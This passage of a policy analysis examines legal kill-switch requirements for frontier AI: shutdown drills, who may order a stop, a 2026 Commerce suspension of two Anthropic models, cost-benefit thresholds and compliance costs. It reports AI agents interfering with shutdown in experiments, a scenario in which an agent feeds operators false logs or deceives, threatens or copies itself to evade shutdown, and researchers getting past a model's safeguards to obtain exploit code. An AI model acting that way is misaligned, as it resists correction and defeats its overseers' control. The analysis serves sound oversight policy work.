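
A law should limit the time until the last copy stops, because a dangerous agent may need only one copy to do harm. It should also require the developer to report anything the drill missed. Meridian could truthfully announce that most of its copies stopped within six minutes, but the last one did not stop until the next day because Meridian did not know about the 12 copies.

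The witness could find forgotten copies by comparing Meridian's list with records that Meridian's model cannot easily alter, such as cloud bills, network traffic and electricity use. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent gives its operator false logs, so a witness who relied on the operator's dashboard would see nothing wrong. Világgazdaság reports that some AI agents have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in experiments, so some drills should assume that the model will not cooperate.

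Drills should also measure how long detection takes. If 1,000 agents each take ten actions a minute, a six-minute shutdown allows 60,000 more actions. If the company needs three days to notice the problem, the agents take about 43 million actions before the shutdown begins. The witness could sometimes stage a harmless imitation of misbehavior, without telling the monitoring team, and measure the time from when it starts.

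Most drills need not disconnect customers. Meridian could practice in stages, first halving the model's speed, then blocking agents from the internet, suspending new requests, and finally stopping the model. It could test a full stop at one data center while the others handle that center's requests. That would not test whether every site can stop at once, so the law should require one complete drill before each major release, when no customer yet depends on the model.

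Existing proposals differ in how much proof they require that a shutdown works. The Kill Switch Act requires the government to verify a shutdown after ordering one, but the bill itself requires no earlier test, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch does not work. California's proposal for periodic independent tests is better. OpenAI's embedded assessors could be early witnesses to such tests, since the company says they can access its monitoring systems and source code when an evaluation requires it. However, none of their announced assignments includes a shutdown drill.

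Standards would also help by making companies' results comparable. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro. These would be more useful if they specified exactly when timing starts and stops.

### Objections to the requirement

Some opponents say that a shutdown requirement cannot be met. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that much of Silicon Valley criticized SB 1047's "technically infeasible requirements", although the complaint was about the bill in general. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centers, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

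She is right about models that anyone can download, but SB 1047 already excluded copies outside the developer's control. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June is good evidence that it can at least cut off customers from the copies it controls. Licensed copies are only partly under the developer's control. The law could make them easier to stop by letting developers share weights privately only with recipients who agree to stop within a fixed time and take part in the drills.

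Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach far beyond dangerous models. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. A high compute threshold would exempt most such specialized software from needing its own switch. But if that software relies on a frontier model, it will still fail when the developer shuts the model down.

A shutdown could hurt businesses that depend on the model. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warns that workflows could break overnight, and that a switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to rely on the same few models. These are strong reasons to require notice to users where time allows, and to require graduated controls, without which a developer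 may have to cut off everyone. They are weaker reasons to oppose the shutdown capability itself, since it disrupts nobody until someone uses it.

The Kill Switch Act suggests moving users to an earlier version, which would often help, but that version may have the same flaw. A hospital or power company would be safer with a tested alternative from a different developer, or a way to manage without AI for a few days. Developers cannot arrange this for all their customers, so operators of critical services should share the duty to plan for it.

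The most serious objection is that an off switch could give false comfort. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in lectures published with Wiblin that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues explain that a shutdown could fail because a capable system might persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would otherwise stop it, or set itself up on other computers faster than anyone could detect it. They also think current policy proposals focus too much on who should decide on a shutdown and too little on how it would work.

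This is a good reason not to rely on shutdown alone, but many incidents will involve less capable systems or begin on machines the developer still controls. Guccione supports the requirement on that basis, arguing that a kill switch would not make AI secure but would set an emergency baseline that every frontier developer has to meet. Lawmakers can reduce the false comfort by making each developer state what its shutdown would not reach, such as licensed copies or agents running on customers' machines. They should also keep strict rules on protecting weights, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model, just as it cannot recall an open-weight release.

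## Deciding who may order a shutdown

A developer that can stop its model may still refuse to, or may disagree that anything is wrong. A shutdown order gives the decision to a public official. No US statute specifically authorizes such orders, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect, and two of Anthropic's models went offline for about 18 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

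Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. When Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came about 24 hours later.

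The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a license before any foreign person could use either model. Fortune (2026) notes that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running.

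Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss of access weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

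Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order went much further and covered every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

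It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users send questions and receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the same rules exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

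The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, including some that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In practice, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

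Anthropic says the danger was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. The government may have had intelligence it did not share, so outsiders cannot be sure this was a false alarm. But even if the concern was sound, the order was far broader than necessary. Officials could have asked for the new filter first or suspended only cybersecurity work. Because they did neither, organizations that defend critical infrastructure waited two weeks for a tool made for that purpose.

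The order may have influenced companies that never received one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to agree.

Six days after the order, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to change before access could be restored (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Two of the signatories, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the AI Kill Switch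 Act and the FRONTIER Act five weeks after the letter.

### Four powers compared

Of the four powers in the table, only the European Commission's is in force.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's November proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
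| Evidence | No standard stated | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | For the Legislature to set | No separate standard for a restriction |
| Lesser steps | Suspending certain accounts or uses | Limits on certain users, uses or channels | For the Legislature to set | Safeguards or binding commitments |
| Route to court | Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | For the Legislature to set | EU General Court |
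| How it ends | No expiry date | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | For the Legislature to set | No expiry date |

Congressman Ted Lieu describes the Kill Switch Act as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the U.S. House of Representatives text applies only after an incident has happened. Covered incidents are unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Homeland Security could not have used the bill in June, because Amazon's researchers had shown only what Fable 5 might do.

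The bill is also too permissive, because it defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An AI office assistant that reorganizes the wrong files could qualify. A better trigger would let the Secretary act on a credible risk before anyone is hurt, but only if the expected harm is severe. The bill does require the response to be proportionate to the incident.

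A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile. Lieu's bill gives no conditions for lifting the order, so it does not answer the question he had asked Lutnick about restoring access.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer must first have a chance to respond and correct the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. A final order requires a written finding that includes the facts behind it. Both kinds must state what would end the restriction, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. An order can also cover training and internal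 use, which fall outside the European Commission's power over the European market.

Under this bill, Lutnick would have had to conclude that Fable 5 posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with California's thresholds for casualties and damage. If Anthropic's account is right, he would have struggled to do so. But he might still have avoided the bill's procedure, which is mandatory only when federal officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter instead cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Congress could prevent this by making the procedure mandatory for any emergency restriction on a frontier model.

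The bill also lets the Secretary avoid preparing a technical assessment before making a finding, because an assessment is required only if the department has already published methods for one. A statute should require the department to publish these methods by a fixed date.

California's proposal, as CalMatters describes it, is much less detailed. Allowing an order only after the company refuses to act gives the developer, which usually understands the system best, the first chance to respond. It could also waste time if the developer disputes that there is anything to contain, so the law should treat silence after a few hours as a refusal. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the state's four advisers, counts reliable shutdown among the hardest questions in AI safety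 governance.

The European power works more slowly. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any commitments offered there binding. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. The process gives the company a fair hearing, but it is better suited to a persistent defect than to an attack already in progress.

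Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The FRONTIER Act is fairly clear about who and what. It is less clear about when, because an official cannot tell from the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" how likely the harm must be or how much disruption is worth accepting to prevent it.

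### When a stop is worth its cost

An official should order a stop when

probability of harm × loss avoided > cost of stopping.

The probability is the chance that the harm would happen without the shutdown and that the shutdown would prevent it. If stolen copies of the model are already running elsewhere, that chance may be small no matter how dangerous the model is.

Suppose a security flaw in Meridian's model could let attackers cause $50 billion of damage during the two weeks Meridian needs to repair it. Taking the model offline for those two weeks would cost Meridian and its customers $1.4 billion, at $100 million a day. A full shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 2.8%, since 2.8% of $50 billion is $1.4 billion.

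Suppose Meridian could instead block only the model's hacking abilities. This would cost $70 million over the two weeks and remove 80% of the risk. The table shows the expected benefit of each choice minus its cost.

| Probability of attack | Block hacking only | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $330 million | –$900 million |
| 5% | $1.93 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 20% | $7.93 billion | $8.6 billion |

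At 5%, a full stop is better than doing nothing but worse than the partial measure. It becomes the best choice only above about 13%, where removing the last fifth of the risk is worth the extra $1.33 billion. If the law lets officials order only a full stop, they will therefore either stop too much or do nothing.

Officials will rarely know the probability of an attack. Suppose the partial measure is unavailable, and they think there is an 80% chance that the probability is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The average is 2.08%, so a two-week stop would cost $1.4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.04 billion. But if a two-day investigation would reveal which estimate is right, officials could stop the model for two days and extend the stop to two weeks only if the probability is 10%. The expected cost falls to $440 million, and the stop still avoids about $1 billion of expected loss.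 Uncertainty is thus a good reason for a short stop with an investigation, even when a long stop is not justified.

A shutdown is justified at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be irreversible, because Meridian can undo the shutdown by switching its model back on. If officials count each dollar of irreversible loss as three, the threshold for a two-week shutdown falls from 2.8% to about 0.9%, so a 1% risk is enough to justify it. The multiplier is a moral judgment, so the official should have to state and defend it. The same multiplier must apply to irreversible harm caused by the shutdown, such as a patient's death when a hospital's software fails.

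Even a good rule for ordering shutdowns produces many false alarms. If officials ordered 20 full shutdowns, each at a 5% risk of disaster, they would expect to prevent one disaster, avoiding a $50 billion loss at a total cost of $28 billion. The other 19 shutdowns would look needless afterwards. Legislators should therefore judge an official by the evidence available at the time, because a fortnight without a disaster is weak evidence of whether the order was justified.

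Neither federal bill requires an emergency order to weigh the harm a shutdown would prevent against the losses it would cause. Under the FRONTIER Act, safety assessments must weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but emergency orders need not. Under the Kill Switch Act, the response is compared with the incident, but not with the losses the response would cause. A simple addition would require whoever issues the order to estimate both the harm and the losses, and to explain why a narrower measure would not be enough.

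### Misuse of the power

An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Rasser points out that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. A senior Pentagon official had also called Anthropic's chief executive a liar. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part in the June order, though his argument for reform does not depend on it.

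Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers, proper funding, and safeguards against industry capture. Critics might expect companies or politicians to control the agency, but Rasser argues that they already have more influence without one, because in June the government acted on one technology company's unverified claims about another. This is a strong argument for giving someone the job of checking the evidence, but a weaker argument that a new agency would stay independent when a president wanted a particular answer.

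The FRONTIER Act would give a cabinet secretary the power to order a shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but would also appoint that person and could overrule the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office meant to run it. The bill's better protections are disclosure and a time limit. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

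The sponsors of both bills think the greater danger is leaving the government without proper authority. Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that advanced models are already breaking into other companies' systems. His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, wants AI to keep advancing but says in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that people must remain able to control it. Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

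A carefully limited shutdown power could reduce the risk of misuse. The June order shows that officials who lack a suitable law may stretch an unsuitable one, and a company then has to argue about what "export" means instead of whether its model is dangerous.

### Services that cannot simply stop

Stopping an established model would probably cause more disruption than the June suspension did. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and they could return to Anthropic's older models. If the government stopped a model that hospitals and power companies had used for a year, some of them would have no ready replacement.

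The Kill Switch Act deals with the danger to critical infrastructure at the wrong stage. Homeland Security must consider that danger when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, but not when it orders a shutdown. After an order, the company would have to notify users as soon as practicable, which may be after the service has stopped. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary exempt particular users but does not require the Secretary to consider who needs an exemption.

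Suppose critical services account for $40 million of the $100 million daily cost of stopping Meridian's model, but only 2% of the risk of an attack. Exempting them would cut the cost of a two-week stop from $1.4 billion to $840 million and give up only 2% of the protection. This works when the danger comes from criminals who misuse ordinary accounts, but not when the model itself is trying to escape control, because a copy in a hospital could be as dangerous as any other. The agency should therefore list critical users before an emergency and decide for each kind of danger whether they can stay connected.

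### Acting before a court decides

A shutdown order should take effect immediately, and a judge should review it within days. If the order had to wait for a court, the harm could happen first. In the Meridian example, a 5% risk spread evenly over two weeks means an expected loss of about $179 million for each day of delay, compared with $100 million for each day of shutdown. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is only about $36 million a day, so the shutdown wastes about $64 million for each day a court takes to correct the order.

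Both federal bills let orders take effect before a court rules, but the FRONTIER Act makes the company wait too long for court review. A developer has ten days to request a hearing within the Commerce Department, which then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. But no court may review or suspend a provisional order, which can last 45 days, until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. An unjustified suspension as long as June's could therefore end without any court considering whether the evidence supported it.

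Congress could instead let a judge hear the case within a week, in private where the evidence is secret. Federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders, which are similar. An order issued without notice to the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Judges can check whether the official had real evidence and considered narrower measures, even though they are not experts in AI. The FRONTIER Act says a court may overturn a final order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Applying that standard in the first week would still leave the official considerable room to act on incomplete evidence.

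## Estimating the cost to innovation

A shutdown order costs a developer nothing until an official issues one, but developers must pay every year to write frameworks, admit auditors and practice shutdowns. Opponents of these duties often call them a threat to innovation. That phrase combines four separate costs:

- the staff time and fees that a company spends on compliance;
- the revenue and benefits lost when a release comes later;
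- the companies that never enter the market, or that hold back to stay below a legal threshold;
- the research projects and open-weight releases that companies abandon.

Staff time and fees are the easiest costs to measure and, for a leading developer, probably the smallest. The others are harder to measure because researchers cannot observe the models that companies would have released under a different law.

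| Cost | Disclosure | Audits | Shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and fees | Writing and updating documents | The auditor's fee, and staff to answer questions | Engineering, record-keeping and drills |
| Delay | Little, since the report can appear on release day | None from a yearly audit; perhaps weeks if an assessment must come first | Short, if the law requires a drill before release |
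| Entry and growth | Small | Largest for companies just above the threshold | Moderate, since a young company must build the controls early |
| Research and open weights | Possible, if candid reports invite lawsuits | Possible, if developers fear losing trade secrets | Severe, if the duty covers downloaded copies |

Industry groups have raised concerns about trade secrets most often when discussing audits. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says a federal bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' secrets at risk. The concern is reasonable, but a law can reduce the risk with security rules and limits on auditors' later employment. There seems to be no documented case of a developer dropping a project over this concern.

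### French firms with 50 employees

The best measurement of how a regulatory threshold affects innovation comes from France. A French company with 50 or more workers must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and must appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used records of all French firms to study how these duties affect patenting.

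They found that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. This proves little by itself, because firms of that size may differ from others for many reasons. They therefore also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their existing export markets. Firms usually innovate more when their markets grow, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past it.

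Using a model fitted to these results, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. That would lower yearly economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They also found that the rules discouraged only minor patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for an invention big enough to justify the extra burden. Firms' behavior near the threshold is well documented, but the 5.7% depends on the model.

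SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could discourage growth in the same way, though probably not among the leading developers. To stay under it, a company whose revenue is about to triple from just under $500 million would have to turn away about $1 billion of sales. Writing a safety framework and reporting on its risks should cost far less. The French result fits a slow-growing developer better. It may also fit a company that can choose the size of its next training run, since stopping just short of 10^26 operations might make the model only slightly less capable.

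The finding about radical inventions is mildly reassuring for frontier research, but it is too uncertain for a drafter to rely on. Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of multinational firms that found the opposite pattern for job-protection laws. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI because developers keep many advances secret.

### European privacy law and mobile apps

Critics of technology regulation often cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that the law drove out over a third of available apps and cut the rate of new app entry by 47.2%.

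Some of the apps that never appeared would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the benefit users receive beyond what they pay, by 32%.

These numbers are probably too high. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study had no comparison group and that Apple's app store, which GDPR also affected, had no similar drop. Google had begun removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store in one day, over a month before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought these came too early or too late to explain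 the exits. The Oxford response argues that Janßen and colleagues missed the main round of removals.

The study's survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence that GDPR had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed. It cannot confirm the larger estimates because it counts developers instead of apps and misses those who had already left the business.

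Very little of this transfers to companies that train frontier models. A few thousand dollars in legal fees can keep a small app from being released, but won't stop a company from starting a training run that costs tens of millions. GDPR also limited how apps could make money from personal data, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A requirement to publish a safety framework, by contrast, doesn't restrict what a developer can sell.

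The argument that success is unpredictable does apply to start-ups. If a law covered companies that train small models or adapt existing ones, it would discourage some that would have built something valuable, and nobody could know which ones.

### Audits of companies' financial controls

US financial law offers the closest comparison with a yearly AI audit. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on whether a public company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission have since exempted many smaller and newer companies from this requirement.

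*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examines a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost the exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay auditors to help them prepare. GAO cautions that the sample does not represent all public companies.

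Companies also spend money on internal compliance. In a 2023 survey cited by GAO, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend about 0.06% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would spend less than 0.004%.

The cost can also grow after the law takes effect. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the accounting regulator's changing demands, but the regulator's officials said the standard had not changed since 2007. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* quotes the head of Arcutis, a biotechnology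 company founded in 2016, as saying the company has spent $11 million complying with section 404(b).

It is less clear whether these costs keep companies off the stock market. Cunningham (2025), of the University of Delaware, told Congress that section 404(b) deters new listings and leads some companies to leave, but GAO considers the effect of the 2012 exemptions on the number of new listings unclear. The SEC has proposed further exemptions, which would cover about 60% of the companies that now need the auditor's report, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

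Financial audits are probably a better guide to how audit costs would be distributed among frontier AI companies than to how large those costs would be. Much of an audit's cost does not depend on the company's size, so small companies pay a greater share of their revenue. But AI auditors have not had decades to standardize their work, as financial auditors have, so their early fees could be much higher.

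### What AI laws might cost

There seems to be no careful public estimate of what SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice costs a developer. The closest figure for SB 53 is an estimate for New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is similar. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours one frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost roughly $210,000 to $560,000.

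Rinehart, who writes for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, treats the wide range of the chatbots' estimates as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only mean that chatbots are bad at estimating them. The bill he used also included a yearly audit that New York later removed, so the figures probably overstate the cost of the final act. They overstate the added cost even more for companies that were already publishing safety frameworks.

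He had tried the method before on a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. Officials expected compliance to take 333 hours. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, the chatbot Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. The analysis concludes that chatbots consistently predict much higher costs than officials do, but ChatGPT's first-year estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was 14% above it. A version posted on LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, acknowledges that compliance estimates in general are "notoriously unreliable".

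The EU Code probably costs more than SB 53 because it requires fuller reports and usually outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic frontier audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and the most demanding ones several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these numbers, and they want audits to become common.

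Embedded evaluation could cost far more than a basic audit. Anthropic's planned investment in its program with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. That figure is for a program rather than a single audit, but a legislature that required something similar should budget for more than a basic audit.

Several papers assume that the burden is light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes national and international controls on AI, asserts that compliance would cost a small fraction as much as development. The claim is plausible for staff and fees, but it leaves out delay.

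### Claims about many state laws at once

The largest figure in the debate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. In November 2025 he estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster AI adoption.

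The $600 billion estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much productivity is lost as a result. The analysis also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and SB 53 would be only one of them. Even if the estimate were accurate, a drafter could learn very little from it about the cost of making a few companies publish safety frameworks or admit auditors.

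A figure from the US Chamber of Commerce has the same limitation. Crenshaw writes that new rules will cost small businesses in California nearly $16,000 a year each, but those rules concern privacy and cybersecurity, and SB 53 places no duties on a coffee shop that uses a chatbot.

Frontier developers face different rules in different states. A law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), concludes that New York has created another unique standard, partly because of its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster is more optimistic and suggests that New York's amendments may make it easier to comply in several states. A developer can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, so the extra cost is mostly for a second form and a second set of lawyers. That cost would rise quickly if states required different tests or separate audits of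 the same model.

CCIA president Matt Schruers argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. His examples included age-verification laws that conflict with limits on collecting personal data (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that lawmakers must decide what an AI audit would measure before they require one. This objection applies more strongly to safety assessments than to checks of whether a company keeps its own published promises.

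*A.G. File No. 2025-034* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) reviews a proposed ballot initiative for a California commission that would certify frontier developers' safety plans, investigate companies and, in limited cases, delay increases in a system's capabilities. The office expects the initiative to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would generally cover through fees, penalties and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their revenue from California.

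Such a charge rises with a company's revenue, unlike most audit fees. If a developer with $68 billion in revenue earned a tenth of it in California, it would pay up to $34 million, while one with $500 million would pay up to $250,000. The Legislative Analyst's Office did not quantify the effect on innovation. It said that companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue, but that it is uncertain whether they would.

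### The same audit for a small and a large developer

Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $5 million a year, with $3 million for the auditor and $2 million for the developer's own staff. Quillon, the start-up from the earlier examples, has grown to $500 million in revenue. The other company is about as large as Anthropic, which had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic earned roughly $17 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate of $68 billion a year.

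The table also shows the cost of releasing a new model one month late. It assumes the model would have raised the company's revenue by 10% that month, since customers can keep paying for the older models during the delay.

| | Quillon | Company of Anthropic's size |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $68 billion |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.007% |
| Average monthly revenue | $42 million | $5.7 billion |
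| Revenue lost to a one-month delay | $4.2 million | $570 million |

If Quillon has a 10% profit margin, the audit would take $5 million of its $50 million profit. That share is nearly four times the profit tax rate that Aghion and colleagues estimated for the French rules. A legislature could reduce this burden by requiring a shorter audit at first, or by paying part of the fee from a fund that developers pay into in proportion to their revenue.

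The fee is trivial for the large company. Even if its audit cost $20 million because it has more models and staff to examine, that would be 0.03% of its yearly revenue. A month's delay would cost it over 100 times as much as the $5 million audit. If it released four such models a year, each a month late, it would lose about $2.3 billion, or 3.3% of its yearly revenue.

Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of lost innovation. The company would save some of the cost of running the new model, and its researchers could keep working during the wait. If the law delayed its rivals equally, the company would also lose fewer customers to them. But a hospital or laboratory that could have used the model would lose a month of benefits, and the developer's accounts would not include that loss.

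Lawmakers worried about innovation at the frontier should therefore pay more attention to how long an audit takes than to its fee. An assessor who works inside the company during training can finish most of the tests before the model is ready. The law could then set a short deadline for checking the final version and let the developer proceed if the assessor misses it without good reason.

### Start-ups and open-weight developers

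Most start-ups never train a model large enough for these laws to apply. The laws would affect them indirectly, through higher prices for the frontier models their products use or later access to them. The audit in the example would cost the large company less than one cent per $100 of sales, so higher prices are unlikely to matter much. A late release could matter more to a start-up whose product depends on a new capability.

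Open-weight developers, however, may earn nothing from the model itself. Openfield, the hardware company in the earlier examples, has $2 billion in revenue from other products. It could afford a $5 million audit, which would take 0.25% of that revenue, but its managers might decide that releasing a free model isn't worth the expense. A university or nonprofit that trained a frontier model might have no sales to help cover the cost.

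A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would forbid a developer to deploy a covered model, including as open source, unless it took part in a government testing program. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rule. The bill would still allow open releases, but a developer that expected a long review might keep the weights private or stop at a smaller model.

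A shutdown duty that covered downloaded copies would end open releases, because no developer could comply. The main American proposals limit the duty to avoid this, but a drafter who left out those limits would ban frontier open-weight models, perhaps unintentionally.

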